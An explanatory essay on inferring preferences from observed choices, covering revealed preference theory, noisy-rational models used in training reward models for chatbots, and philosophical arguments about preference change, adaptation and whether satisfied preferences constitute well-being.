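# Learning changing and reason-responsive preferences from observed choices

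## Preference, choice and well-being

Learning preferences from choices means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have done this since the 1930s, mostly with purchases, and engineers now do it with clicks and people's ratings of chatbot answers. Many in both groups then infer that what is good for a person is getting what they want. Either inference can be wrong, because people change their minds, act for reasons that purchase records don't reveal, give in to temptation, and sometimes face options they cannot rank.

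### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes such total preferences from partial ones, which concern a single aspect. Someone choosing a design for a building may prefer one plan for its cost and another for its looks. Her total preference is how she ranks the plans after weighing every aspect. Philosophers often treat her partial preferences as her reasons for that ranking.

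Logicians write A ≽ B when a person considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she is indifferent between them. A preference relation is the set of all these comparisons over some set of options, and economists usually require it to meet two conditions.

One requirement is completeness, which means that every pair of options is ranked: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Everyday choices don't require this much. A shopper who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. More information or thought would close many such gaps, but perhaps not all. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda die out.

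The other is transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and critics doubt that she would. Still, most economists consider transitivity part of being rational.

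A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option gets a higher number. Any complete and transitive preference relation over a finite set of options has a utility function, but some over infinite sets do not. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 and 1 represent the same preference as 200 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, building on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, used gambles to give meaning to the differences between the numbers. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. When preferences are incomplete, a preferred option can still get a higher number, but a higher number no longer shows that an option is preferred.

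### Samuelson's revealed preference

Economists once explained demand by assuming that people buy what pleases them most. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure, and used rankings of options instead. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to "start anew", drop the "last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference through choice, without referring to mental states.

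Samuelson's main tool was the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state in terms of prices. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost her no more, she reveals a preference for x over y. Under the axiom, she must not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

Suppose bundle x holds 4 apples and 2 loaves, and bundle y holds 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the first week an apple costs 2 euros and a loaf 1 euro, so x costs 10 euros and y costs 8. The shopper buys x when she could have bought y for less, which reveals a preference for x. In the second week an apple costs 1 euro and a loaf 2 euros, so x costs 8 euros and y costs 10. She buys y, which reveals the opposite preference and violates the axiom.

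If she had bought y in the first week and x in the second, there would be no violation. She would have bought the cheaper bundle each week, and she may not have been able to afford the more expensive one. Testing for a violation therefore requires knowing what she could afford as well as what she bought.

Later economists extended the test to longer loops of choices. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of it exactly when some utility function fits the whole list (leaving aside trivial functions that rate everything equal). One function has to fit purchases from different dates, so the shopper's preferences must stay the same throughout. A shopper who fails may therefore be irrational, or her tastes may have changed. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, addressed the complaint that a failed test does not help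 to describe either the irrationality or the change in tastes, and argued that newer methods could describe changing tastes as well as test for rationality.

Samuelson wanted to replace preferences with choices, but few people followed him. Unlike a choice, which is an action, a preference is a state of mind, and people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as whether their lottery ticket wins. His method survived, though, and most people now use "revealed preference" to mean a preference that an observer attributes to a person because of what she chose from the options available.

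### From choice to welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it) into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists, also known as desire theorists, hold that it consists in getting what one prefers. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as friendship and knowledge benefit a person for some reason other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

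Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone the perfect illusion of writing a great novel. A hedonist has trouble explaining what she would be missing. A desire theorist can explain it easily, because she wanted to write the novel and has not written it. Objective-list theorists can explain it too, but they face the complaint that they prescribe goods to people who neither want nor enjoy them.

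According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, desire theories owe their present dominance to welfare economics, the branch of economics that assesses how well off people are. Economists settled on preferences because of measurement problems rather than thought experiments. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure because they are inside people's heads, and comparing one person's pleasure with another's is even harder, but choices can be observed. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, and choices reveal preferences, then an economist can rank outcomes for a person without asking how she feels.

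Money served as the common scale. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most she would give up to have it. Suppose one resident would pay up to 40 euros a year for a park and her neighbour would pay up to 10. An analyst can add these amounts and compare the total of 50 euros with the park's yearly cost of, say, 45. Cost-benefit analysis does this for large projects and policies, such as motorways and clean-air rules.

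Philosophers have many objections to equating welfare with satisfied preferences, and few defend the view for all of a person's actual preferences. Its defenders usually refine it, for instance by counting only idealised preferences, those a person would have with full information and sound reasoning.

### Machines that learn from choices

Machine learning researchers adopted much of this framework. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace its influence on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with people's values, and on recommender systems, whose designers often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

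In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, scores each action or state at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be roughly the best available. For example, if a commuter cycles the long way round by the river every morning, a reward function that counts only minutes can't explain her route, but one that also gives points for greenery can.

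Engineers who train chatbots more often ask people to compare answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. The question has no answer key, so the engineers need people to judge. They collect many such judgments, fit a reward model that scores new answers the way the judges seem to, and train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

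Human judges are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a theory of their slips. The usual one is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option c rises with its utility U(c), or with its expected utility where the outcome is uncertain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

With only two options on offer, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

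If β is 1 and A's utility exceeds B's by 1, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. β measures how reliably she follows her own preferences. With the same utility gap, she picks A 50% of the time at β = 0 and 95% at β = 3, and the figure approaches 100% as β grows. Since the probability depends only on the product of β and the gap, a careful chooser with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference can produce the same percentages.

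The formula accounts for random errors but not systematic ones, such as the extra weight people give to losses over equal gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this limitation among its main defects. The formula also implies that the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what other options are available, but politeness can change those odds. In the encyclopedia entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes it when there is also an orange, so no fixed pair of utilities for "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

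### One record, five readings

Suppose a canteen at work always offers both beef stew and lentils. For ten weeks a person mostly picks the stew, and after that she mostly picks the lentils. She violates the weak axiom the first time she picks the lentils after having picked the stew, but the violation doesn't explain her choices.

Perhaps her preference simply changed, and she went off stew after eating it for ten weeks. Some authors hold that such changes are only apparent and that something stable always lies underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments against this view. Appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people remember liking things as children that bore them now. And if tastes and appetites never really changed, it would be hard to make sense of refining a taste, or of restraining an appetite in order to lose it eventually.

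She may also have stopped choosing the stew because she came to see a reason against it, or to care about one. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that it prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she drops the belief. Her ranking of toothpastes would change even though she still wanted healthy teeth. Similarly, the diner in the canteen may have learned how the beef supplier keeps its cattle. Or she may have known for years and only now begun to mind, in which case her values changed. Either way, her preference is reason-responsive, meaning that she holds it for a reason and would revise it if the reason no longer applied. If the canteen found a better supplier, she would go back to the stew, whereas someone who had merely tired of stew would not.

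Her situation may also have changed while her preferences stayed the same. The price of the stew may have gone up, the cook may have left, or a vegetarian colleague may have begun to share her table and she is polite in the way Erna is. Under the old conditions she would still choose as she did before. In that case, the observer used the labels "A" and "B" both before and after week ten, although the options had changed.

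Temptation is another possible explanation, and it would mean that some choices conflict with what the chooser wants. Many people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would also rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. When day 50 arrives, they may well take the single apple. This is present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate moment, and it leads them to overturn their own plans. Our canteen customer may have meant to eat lentils from the start but given in to the smell of the stew for ten weeks. Or her doctor may have told her to eat more iron-rich meat, and since week eleven she has been giving in to the shorter queue at the lentil counter. A simple mistake, such as misreading the menu, can also affect someone's choices for weeks, and the log does not show whether the stew or the lentils were the lapse.

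The last possibility is that neither dish is better for her, but they are not equally good either. The stew is hearty, the lentils are light, and she has no common measure for the two. She has to eat something, so she picks one and keeps choosing it out of habit until some accident leads her to switch. In that case, her choices did not reflect a preference in the first ten weeks or in the weeks since.

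A cook who wanted to please her would act differently in each case. If her taste changed, he should make lentils. If she has a reason, he should make lentils for as long as the reason holds, and perhaps try another supplier. If she switched because of the price, he should look at the price. If she is giving in to temptation, he needs to know in which period she gave in before he can help her. If she is picking without a preference, he can cook what he likes.

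Standard methods cannot distinguish these cases because their users make three assumptions before looking at any data. One is the static-preference assumption, that a single unchanging reward function explains all of a person's choices. Lambert points out that engineers took this assumption from reinforcement learning, where a given action in a given state always earns the same reward, whereas human preferences keep drifting. A learner who relies on it has to treat our customer's change as noise. If the periods before and after the change are equally long, he will conclude that she hardly cares which dish she gets, which is not true of either period.

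A second assumption is that preferences need no reasons behind them, so a learner can model preferences without modeling what produces them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A learner that stores only the resulting score cannot distinguish a customer who stopped ordering stew because they tired of it from one who stopped because they object to the supplier, and it will mispredict one of them when the supplier changes.

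Scoring each dish with a single number assumes that a person's preferences are complete, because the stew's number must be higher than the lentils', lower, or equal. Such scores can't represent a person who has no ranking of the two.

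## Philosophical arguments that satisfied preferences are not well-being

A cook who plans his canteen customer's lunches from her record relies on a simple picture that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, finds throughout mainstream economics. A person ranks the foods on offer, picks from as high up her ranking as price and supply allow, and is better off the higher she gets. The picture rests on two premises:

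1. People choose whichever available option they prefer.
2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.

Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, suspects that the only reason to accept both premises may be that they let economists infer people's welfare from what they buy. Critics have attacked both premises, and much of the trouble is that "prefer" has to mean the same thing in each.

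### From choice to preference

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do, and described two exceptions, sympathy and commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture acts out of sympathy if the thought of it makes her ill, and out of commitment if knowing about it makes her feel no worse but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something about it.

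Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. When the boy protests, his friend asks which he would have taken himself, and he says the small one. The friend replies that the boy has no reason to complain, because that is the one he got. This reply would be fair if the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, since his friend's enjoyment would have made up for it. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment and would have minded having the smaller apple.

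*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) distinguishes sympathy from commitment by the chooser's reason for choosing, not by how well off she expects to be. Someone who records only who took which apple can't tell whether the choice came from sympathy or commitment.

Whether commitment refutes premise 1 depends on what "prefer" means. In Hausman's example, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. If we say she preferred wine, then she chose against her preference and premise 1 is false. If we say that, given the promise, she preferred water, then the example doesn't refute premise 1, but anyone who accepts premise 2 has to claim that the water was better for her.

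In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2011) thinks economists should count the promise as part of the preference, and he rejects two narrower definitions. The first defines preferring something as expecting more benefit from it, which would make it true by definition that people prefer what they believe is good for them. The second leaves moral commitments out of preferences. Anyone who accepted it and equated welfare with satisfied preferences would have to say that Jill is worse off every time she does the right thing against her preference. Hausman grants that doing right is sometimes not good for people, but he rejects the implication that it is always bad for them. Under his own all-things-considered definition, commitment is a problem for premise 2.

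In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing a single preference ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. The canteen customer might eat stew every day and wish she preferred lentils. A log of her lunches can show at most how she ranks the dishes, not how she ranks the tastes she might have had.

Another difficulty for premise 1 is that people's choices can depend on which other options are available. Contraction consistency requires that someone who picks an option from a large menu still pick it when other options are removed. Erna breaks this rule when she politely refuses the last apple. So does a guest who is too polite to take the biggest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one.

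Defenders of the rule reply that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the medium slice when it is the biggest on the plate is one option, and taking it when a bigger one remains for somebody else is another. Under these descriptions the guest is consistent. The reply works, but it requires knowledge the observer had hoped to do without. He has to know that she cares about looking greedy before he can tell which options she faced. And if he may redescribe options however he likes, no pattern of choices will count as inconsistent.

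Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued more generally that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but leave it empty if she has to seat herself. If she picks a hard chair, that doesn't show that she would rather sit on one. Sen added that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, so they may have no complete ranking of the options when they choose.

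Hausman's main argument against defining preference as choice is that choices depend on beliefs too. Shakespeare's Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. He did not prefer death to a life with her, although both were available when he chose. The algebra of a simpler case shows how thoroughly beliefs and preferences mix. Suppose the canteen serves its two dishes from covered pots, and the customer thinks that the stew is in the left pot with probability p and in the right pot otherwise. Her expected utility from the left pot exceeds that from the right by

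(2p − 1) × (U(stew) − U(lentils))

If she goes left, then, leaving ties aside, the observer learns that either she prefers stew and thinks it is probably on the left, or she prefers lentils and thinks the stew is probably on the right. He needs to know either her beliefs or her preferences to work out the other. Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, showed how to recover both together from choices among bets, but only for a chooser who meets very demanding standards of consistency.

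The customer's choices can reveal her preferences if her beliefs are held fixed, but otherwise even a dramatic change in her choices may not reflect a change in her preferences. For example, she may have avoided the lentils for ten weeks because a colleague told her that the kitchen used pork stock, then started ordering them when she learned that it didn't. She would have preferred lentils without pork to stew, and stew to lentils with pork, the whole time.

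### From preference to well-being

Even if the observer knows exactly what the customer prefers, all things considered, he still has to show that she is better off for getting it.

People often prefer things for the sake of others. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad to nurse her father. Premise 1 implies that she preferred to stay, and premise 2 implies that she is better off because she got what she preferred. It would follow that she has sacrificed nothing, and that nobody who knowingly gives something up for another person ever makes a sacrifice, which is hard to believe. The case is a counterexample to premise 2, specifically to its underlying assumption that people's preferences aim at their own good.

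Some people even want to be badly off, perhaps out of guilt. The philosopher Ben Bradley pointed out in 2007 that such a wish can make a preference-satisfaction theory contradict itself. Suppose a life is going badly when its total preference satisfaction is below zero, and someone's other preferences leave her at −5. She also wants her life to go badly, with a strength of 10. If it does go badly, she gets her wish, which adds 10 and brings her to 5, so her life is going well. If it goes well, she doesn't get her wish, which subtracts 10 and brings her to −15, so her life is going badly. Few people have such a wish, but a theory of what well-being consists in should be able to describe them.

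A self-interested person can still be wrong about the facts. A man with a cough drinks a tonic that he believes will cure him, and it damages his liver. He got what he preferred and is worse off. Premise 2 fails here because it assumes that people know what their options will do to them. Preference theorists can reasonably reply that the man wanted the tonic only as a means to health, which he didn't get. If they count only what people want for its own sake, they can say that he is worse off. But the till receipt records only that he bought the tonic, not what he wanted for its own sake.

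In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again. Years later she succeeds, but he never hears of it. He got what he wanted, but it seems absurd to say that his own life has improved. The example involves neither sacrifice nor error, and it counts against premise 2 because the preference is satisfied without any effect on the person who has it.

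An obvious response is to count only preferences about one's own life. That takes care of the stranger. It is less clear what to do with a mother who wants her grown children to flourish, since their lives are not hers but few people would call their success irrelevant to how her own life goes. (Parfit raised a further problem about desires that a person has since lost.)

Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to poor options, raise a doubt about preferences based on how they form. Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference theorist has to say that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes once he has stopped wanting them. Elster objected to how the fox's preference changed, which happened without his noticing and because of what he couldn't have. He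 contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, and with trying something and finding out that one dislikes it. If the stew had become too expensive for the canteen customer, and she had then persuaded herself that she had never cared for beef, she would be in the fox's position.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with how deprivation affects what people want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes Sen's observation that a person who has known mostly misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone from a luckier background. Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who seem to have felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. An economist who had asked them beforehand how much they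 wanted a well might have concluded that a well would do them little good. Premise 2 requires preferences to be a fair measure of how people are doing, but in such cases deprivation has changed the preferences themselves.

A person can make a resigned choice without having adapted her preferences. Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that women in examples like Nussbaum's are often making the best of a bad situation and would take a better option if they had one. If so, there is nothing wrong with their preferences, and the observer's mistake is to treat a choice among a few options as a judgment on options the women never had. Some adaptation is also healthy. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching may be doing well, and it would be odd to dismiss her new preference because she would not have formed it without the injury.

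### Informed, laundered and idealised preferences

The economist John Harsanyi proposed one version of idealised preferences in 1977. He defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have with full information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy, when adding up the welfare of a society.

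Harsanyi's proposal works well for the man and his tonic, because he would not have taken it if he had known what it did. It may also work for some of the women in the village, since they wanted more once they knew more. It doesn't work for the woman who nurses her father, because she isn't confused about anything. Fanciullo points out that someone can prefer to take on a harm in another person's place without being irrational, so she might still prefer it if she were perfectly rational.

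Gabriel traces the difficulty to David Hume's view that full information and skill at choosing means are compatible with any goal, including hurting oneself. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person would also choose worthwhile goals, and so would not devote her life to counting blades of grass, but they don't agree on which goals are worthwhile. And if a preference counts only when its object is worth having, it is fair to ask what the preference itself adds to her well-being, since an objective-list theorist would say that the object is good for her whether or not she wants it.

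The term "laundering" comes from a 1986 essay by the political theorist Robert Goodin. It means cleaning up people's preferences before counting them, for instance by removing malicious or ill-informed ones. Economists can't observe laundered preferences, but they might argue that actual preferences are a close enough approximation. Hausman rejects this defence because he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even if they are informed, rational and "generally spruced up".

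Laundering preferences also has a circularity problem. To handle sacrifice, the launderer has to remove preferences that don't concern the person's own good. The daughter's decision to stay and nurse her father was partly for her own good if she would have found the job abroad empty while he was ill, but perhaps not if she stayed purely out of duty. To decide whether to remove her preference, the launderer needs some idea of what is good for her, which the laundered preferences were supposed to determine.

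Peter Railton offered a subtler version in 1986. He asked what a fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. In his example, Lonnie feels ill on a trip abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. With full information, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Treating the informed person as an adviser rather than an example to copy matters because she has no use for a map or a doctor, but both can still be good for people who know less.

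But it is not obvious why this adviser's preferences should determine what is good for anyone else. Fanciullo objects that a person and her perfectly rational counterpart might have quite different interests, so satisfying the counterpart's preferences could leave her indifferent or even deeply upset. For example, an idealised version of the canteen customer who has eaten everything and knows all of nutritional science might recommend fermented herring, even though the real customer vomits after eating it.

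A defender of advisers can answer that a competent adviser would know about the customer's stomach and take her present tastes into account, since the advice is for her as she is. This answers the herring case, but it assumes the adviser still cares about her in the right way. An adviser who has become a devoted humanitarian might want her to give away her lunch. If the defender stipulates that he must advise for her own sake, the circularity returns. Another objection, raised by David Sobel in 1994, is that one adviser may be unable to appreciate and compare all the lives open to her, because some ways of life make sense only to someone who hasn't known others.

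*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to recent objections from economics and the philosophy of science, and defends the strong claim that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. Even if that claim is right, people are never perfectly informed, so an analyst can't observe the choices they would make if they were and has to estimate what each person would prefer.

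Fanciullo's own proposal, which doesn't idealise anyone, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Genuine desires are those in which a thing attracts or excites the person, while merely behavioural desires show only in her readiness to act. People who dread the dentist but go anyway have a behavioural desire to go and a genuine desire to stay at home. Jill genuinely prefers the wine and behaviourally prefers the water. According to Fanciullo, behavioural preferences are closely connected only with choice and genuine preferences only with welfare, so neither sense of "preference" joins the two as economists wanted.

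If that is right, the argument from choice to welfare fails because "prefer" means something different in each premise. Premise 1 is plausible for behavioural preferences and premise 2 for genuine ones. Fanciullo's distinction explains why each premise can sound so reasonable on its own, although a critic could say that duty matters more to how a life goes than he allows, and that Jill would have been miserable after breaking her promise. The distinction also means that a choice log is hard to interpret, since it records what people were ready to do, whether or not it appealed to them.

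### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Economists could keep using preference data even if they gave up the claim that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare economics requires only that preferences be evidence of well-being. If people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences will be reliable evidence of what is good for them. Similarly, a good wine merchant's choice of a bottle is reliable evidence that the wine is good, but does not make it good.

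On the evidential view, the customer prefers lentils because they are better for her and she can tell, whereas on a preference-satisfaction theory they are better for her because she prefers them. *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* (Hersch, 2015) explains that the evidential view appeals to policymakers because it seems to let them use preferences without deciding which philosophical theory of well-being is correct.

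The two conditions exclude most of the earlier counterexamples. The daughter who nurses her father isn't thinking mainly of her own interests, and the man with the tonic is a bad judge. The conditions also rule out some of the ways economists now use preferences. A household might pay 30 euros a year to keep the air clear over a canyon that none of its members will ever visit. An analyst who adds that sum to the household's welfare has probably misinterpreted it.

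The canteen record is not enough to apply the conditions, because it does not show why the customer switched from stew to lentils. If she switched because the stew had begun to upset her stomach, her choice is good evidence about her welfare. But if she did it for the sake of the cattle, her choice is evidence of what she values, and she may enjoy her lunches less than before.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the defence is unfinished because Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or at least that they are in some other sense the best evidence available. Showing the second would not establish the first, since the best available evidence can still be too unreliable to guide decisions.

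How reliable preferences need to be also depends on whether people's mistakes are independent. Suppose one of two bus routes would be better for all 1,000 residents of a town, and each resident has a 60% chance of preferring it. If their errors are independent, a majority is almost certain to prefer the better route. If they all formed their opinions from the same leaflet, the majority is no more reliable than the leaflet. Advertising, shared habits and shared deprivation also produce shared errors, which collecting more people's preferences doesn't remove.

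Checking how reliable preferences are as evidence of welfare is also difficult. A researcher needs some other measure of welfare to compare them with, and to choose one she needs at least a rough view of what welfare is. The evidential view was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that question. The researcher could perhaps begin with cases on which all the main theories agree, such as avoidable pain. These difficulties don't show that preferences are bad evidence. Most people are presumably decent judges of what to have for lunch and worse judges of pension plans. But Sarch is right that somebody has to establish when preferences are reliable evidence, and Hausman and McPherson's argument doesn't establish this.

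### Happiness and interests as alternatives

In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) opposes a proposal by a number of prominent economists to measure happiness instead of preference satisfaction. He grants that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but he thinks economists are better off measuring preference satisfaction, because "happiness" is ambiguous and there are serious objections to identifying it with welfare. This is consistent with his attack on preference-satisfaction theories, because preference satisfaction can be a useful, if indirect, measure of welfare without being what welfare consists in.

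He particularly criticizes the "objective happiness" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who take welfare to be the sum of momentary pleasures. On this view, an hour at 6 on a pleasure scale followed by an hour at 2 is worth as much as two hours at 4. It doesn't matter whether the person spent the hours raising a child or watching a screen, or would have chosen them. A life inside Nozick's machine could score very well. Defining welfare as happiness doesn't solve the problem of adaptation either, since people who have reconciled themselves to hardship may feel content with it. Experimenters have measured gaps between what people choose and what makes them happy, but these gaps don't show which is the better guide to welfare.

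Gabriel uses several of these arguments against building AI systems that follow people's revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to injustice, so a system that learned from their choices could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. He thinks using informed preferences would remove some errors but still allow harmful goals, and engineers would have to correct the preferences they observe instead of simply learning from them. He finds an objective standard of people's interests more promising as a safeguard against self-harm. But that standard does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so he favours moral principles that people with different values could endorse.

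## Which preferences count when a person changes

Suppose the canteen customer's preference really did change after week ten. The recipes and prices are the same, she has learned nothing new about the beef, and she simply likes lentils better now. While she is on holiday, the canteen starts selling yearly meal plans, and a colleague has promised to pick the one she would prefer. He has to decide whether her old preference for stew still counts, and what to do if eating one dish for a year would change her taste again.

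If she had switched because she learned something about the beef, he could follow her better-informed preference. But Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that people's fundamental preferences sometimes change. In those cases neither preference corrects a factual mistake in the other, and it is much less clear which one a helper should follow.

### Earlier and later selves

The simplest answer is that only present preferences count. Parfit discussed one such view in *Reasons and Persons*, the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils her present aims. On this answer, the colleague would buy the lentil plan. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave an example in 1979 that makes this answer look right. A six-year-old boy decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone thinks the man of fifty, who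 now hates roller coasters, has a reason to get on.

Parfit noticed that the boy's wish may be a special case. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it by then, so if she doesn't, nothing she wanted has gone unfulfilled. But some desires have no such condition. Parfit imagined that when he was young he had wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. His loss of interest doesn't cancel that desire the way it cancels the wish for a swim.

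Anyone who thinks a person should care equally about all parts of her life gives weight to desires she doesn't have yet, and so has to explain why desires she no longer has should count for nothing. Suppose a man wanted to be a poet when he was young because he thought poetry supremely worthwhile, and he has since changed his mind about that. One explanation is that his earlier desire no longer counts because he has given up the ideal behind it. But the same explanation would let people dismiss the desires they expect to have later, whenever they disapprove of the ideals behind them.

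Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

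Many readers feel that the wife should refuse, although she should consent if only her husband's present preferences counted. But the case is weaker evidence for past preferences than it seems, because she made a promise and the peasants stand to gain a great deal. If there were no promise and no peasants, and the young man had wanted only to wear a beard all his life, few people would think she should stop the older man from shaving. The young man's talk of a later self doesn't settle the matter either. If the older man is someone else, the wife has to choose between two people rather than decide what is best for one person who changes.

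Future selves raise a different difficulty, because which of them come to exist depends on what the person does now. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) opens with someone considering marriage who will prefer whichever option they don't choose. Advice to do what they will later be glad of doesn't help, since they will regret either choice. Bykvist replies that they should consider only how they would feel about each life while living it. Suppose they would rate marriage at 4 if they were married, and single life at 5 if they were single. On this view they should stay single, however highly they would rate marriage once single.

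The approach gives a definite answer in cases where regret gives none. However, it doesn't exclude the nobleman's younger self, because he has already lived whatever his wife decides. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise the more serious objection that the approach requires trusting the judgment of future selves. If someone else has shaped a future self to be easy to please, his contentment is poor evidence that he should have been shaped that way.

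Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should weigh all her selves together. Each past, present and future self has a utility function, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted average. For the meal plan, the numbers might look like this, with next year's self rating whichever plan she is then on:

| Self | Weight | Stew plan | Lentil plan |
|---|---|---|---|
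| In the first ten weeks | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Today | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Next year | 0.3 | 6 | 8 |

The stew plan scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.4, and the lentil plan scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.5, so the colleague should buy lentils. If he swapped the weights of the past and present selves, the stew plan would score higher, 6.6 to 5.3.

The result depends on the scale used for each self as well as on the weights. Multiplying the past self's numbers by three, to 24 and 9, doesn't change her preferences, even over gambles, but with the original weights stew would now score higher, by 8.6 to 7.7. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a common scale for a person's different selves, and her choices at any one time don't provide it.

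Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they have two further worries. First, a person who chose new weights at each decision could start plans that she later abandons, even if each set of weights was reasonable. Second, it isn't clear that the weights can be separated from the utilities. A person's horror at who she might become may already be part of how she rates the option that leads there, and a separate weight would then count it twice.

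### Values a person doesn't have yet

All of this assumes that people can say how good each option would be for them. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices they can't. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having had it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Paul's main example is having a first child. The usual way of choosing rationally is to assign a value to each outcome and weight it by its probability. A woman who decides by imagining what parenthood would be like cannot assign a value to having a child, and if she becomes a mother, she may no longer have the preferences she used when deciding.

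Someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents or read surveys of them. Paul objects that this evidence describes other people, and that relying on it alone would leave the person's own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. This seems too strict, because people defer to evidence about others when they choose a medical treatment, and we still regard the choice as their own.

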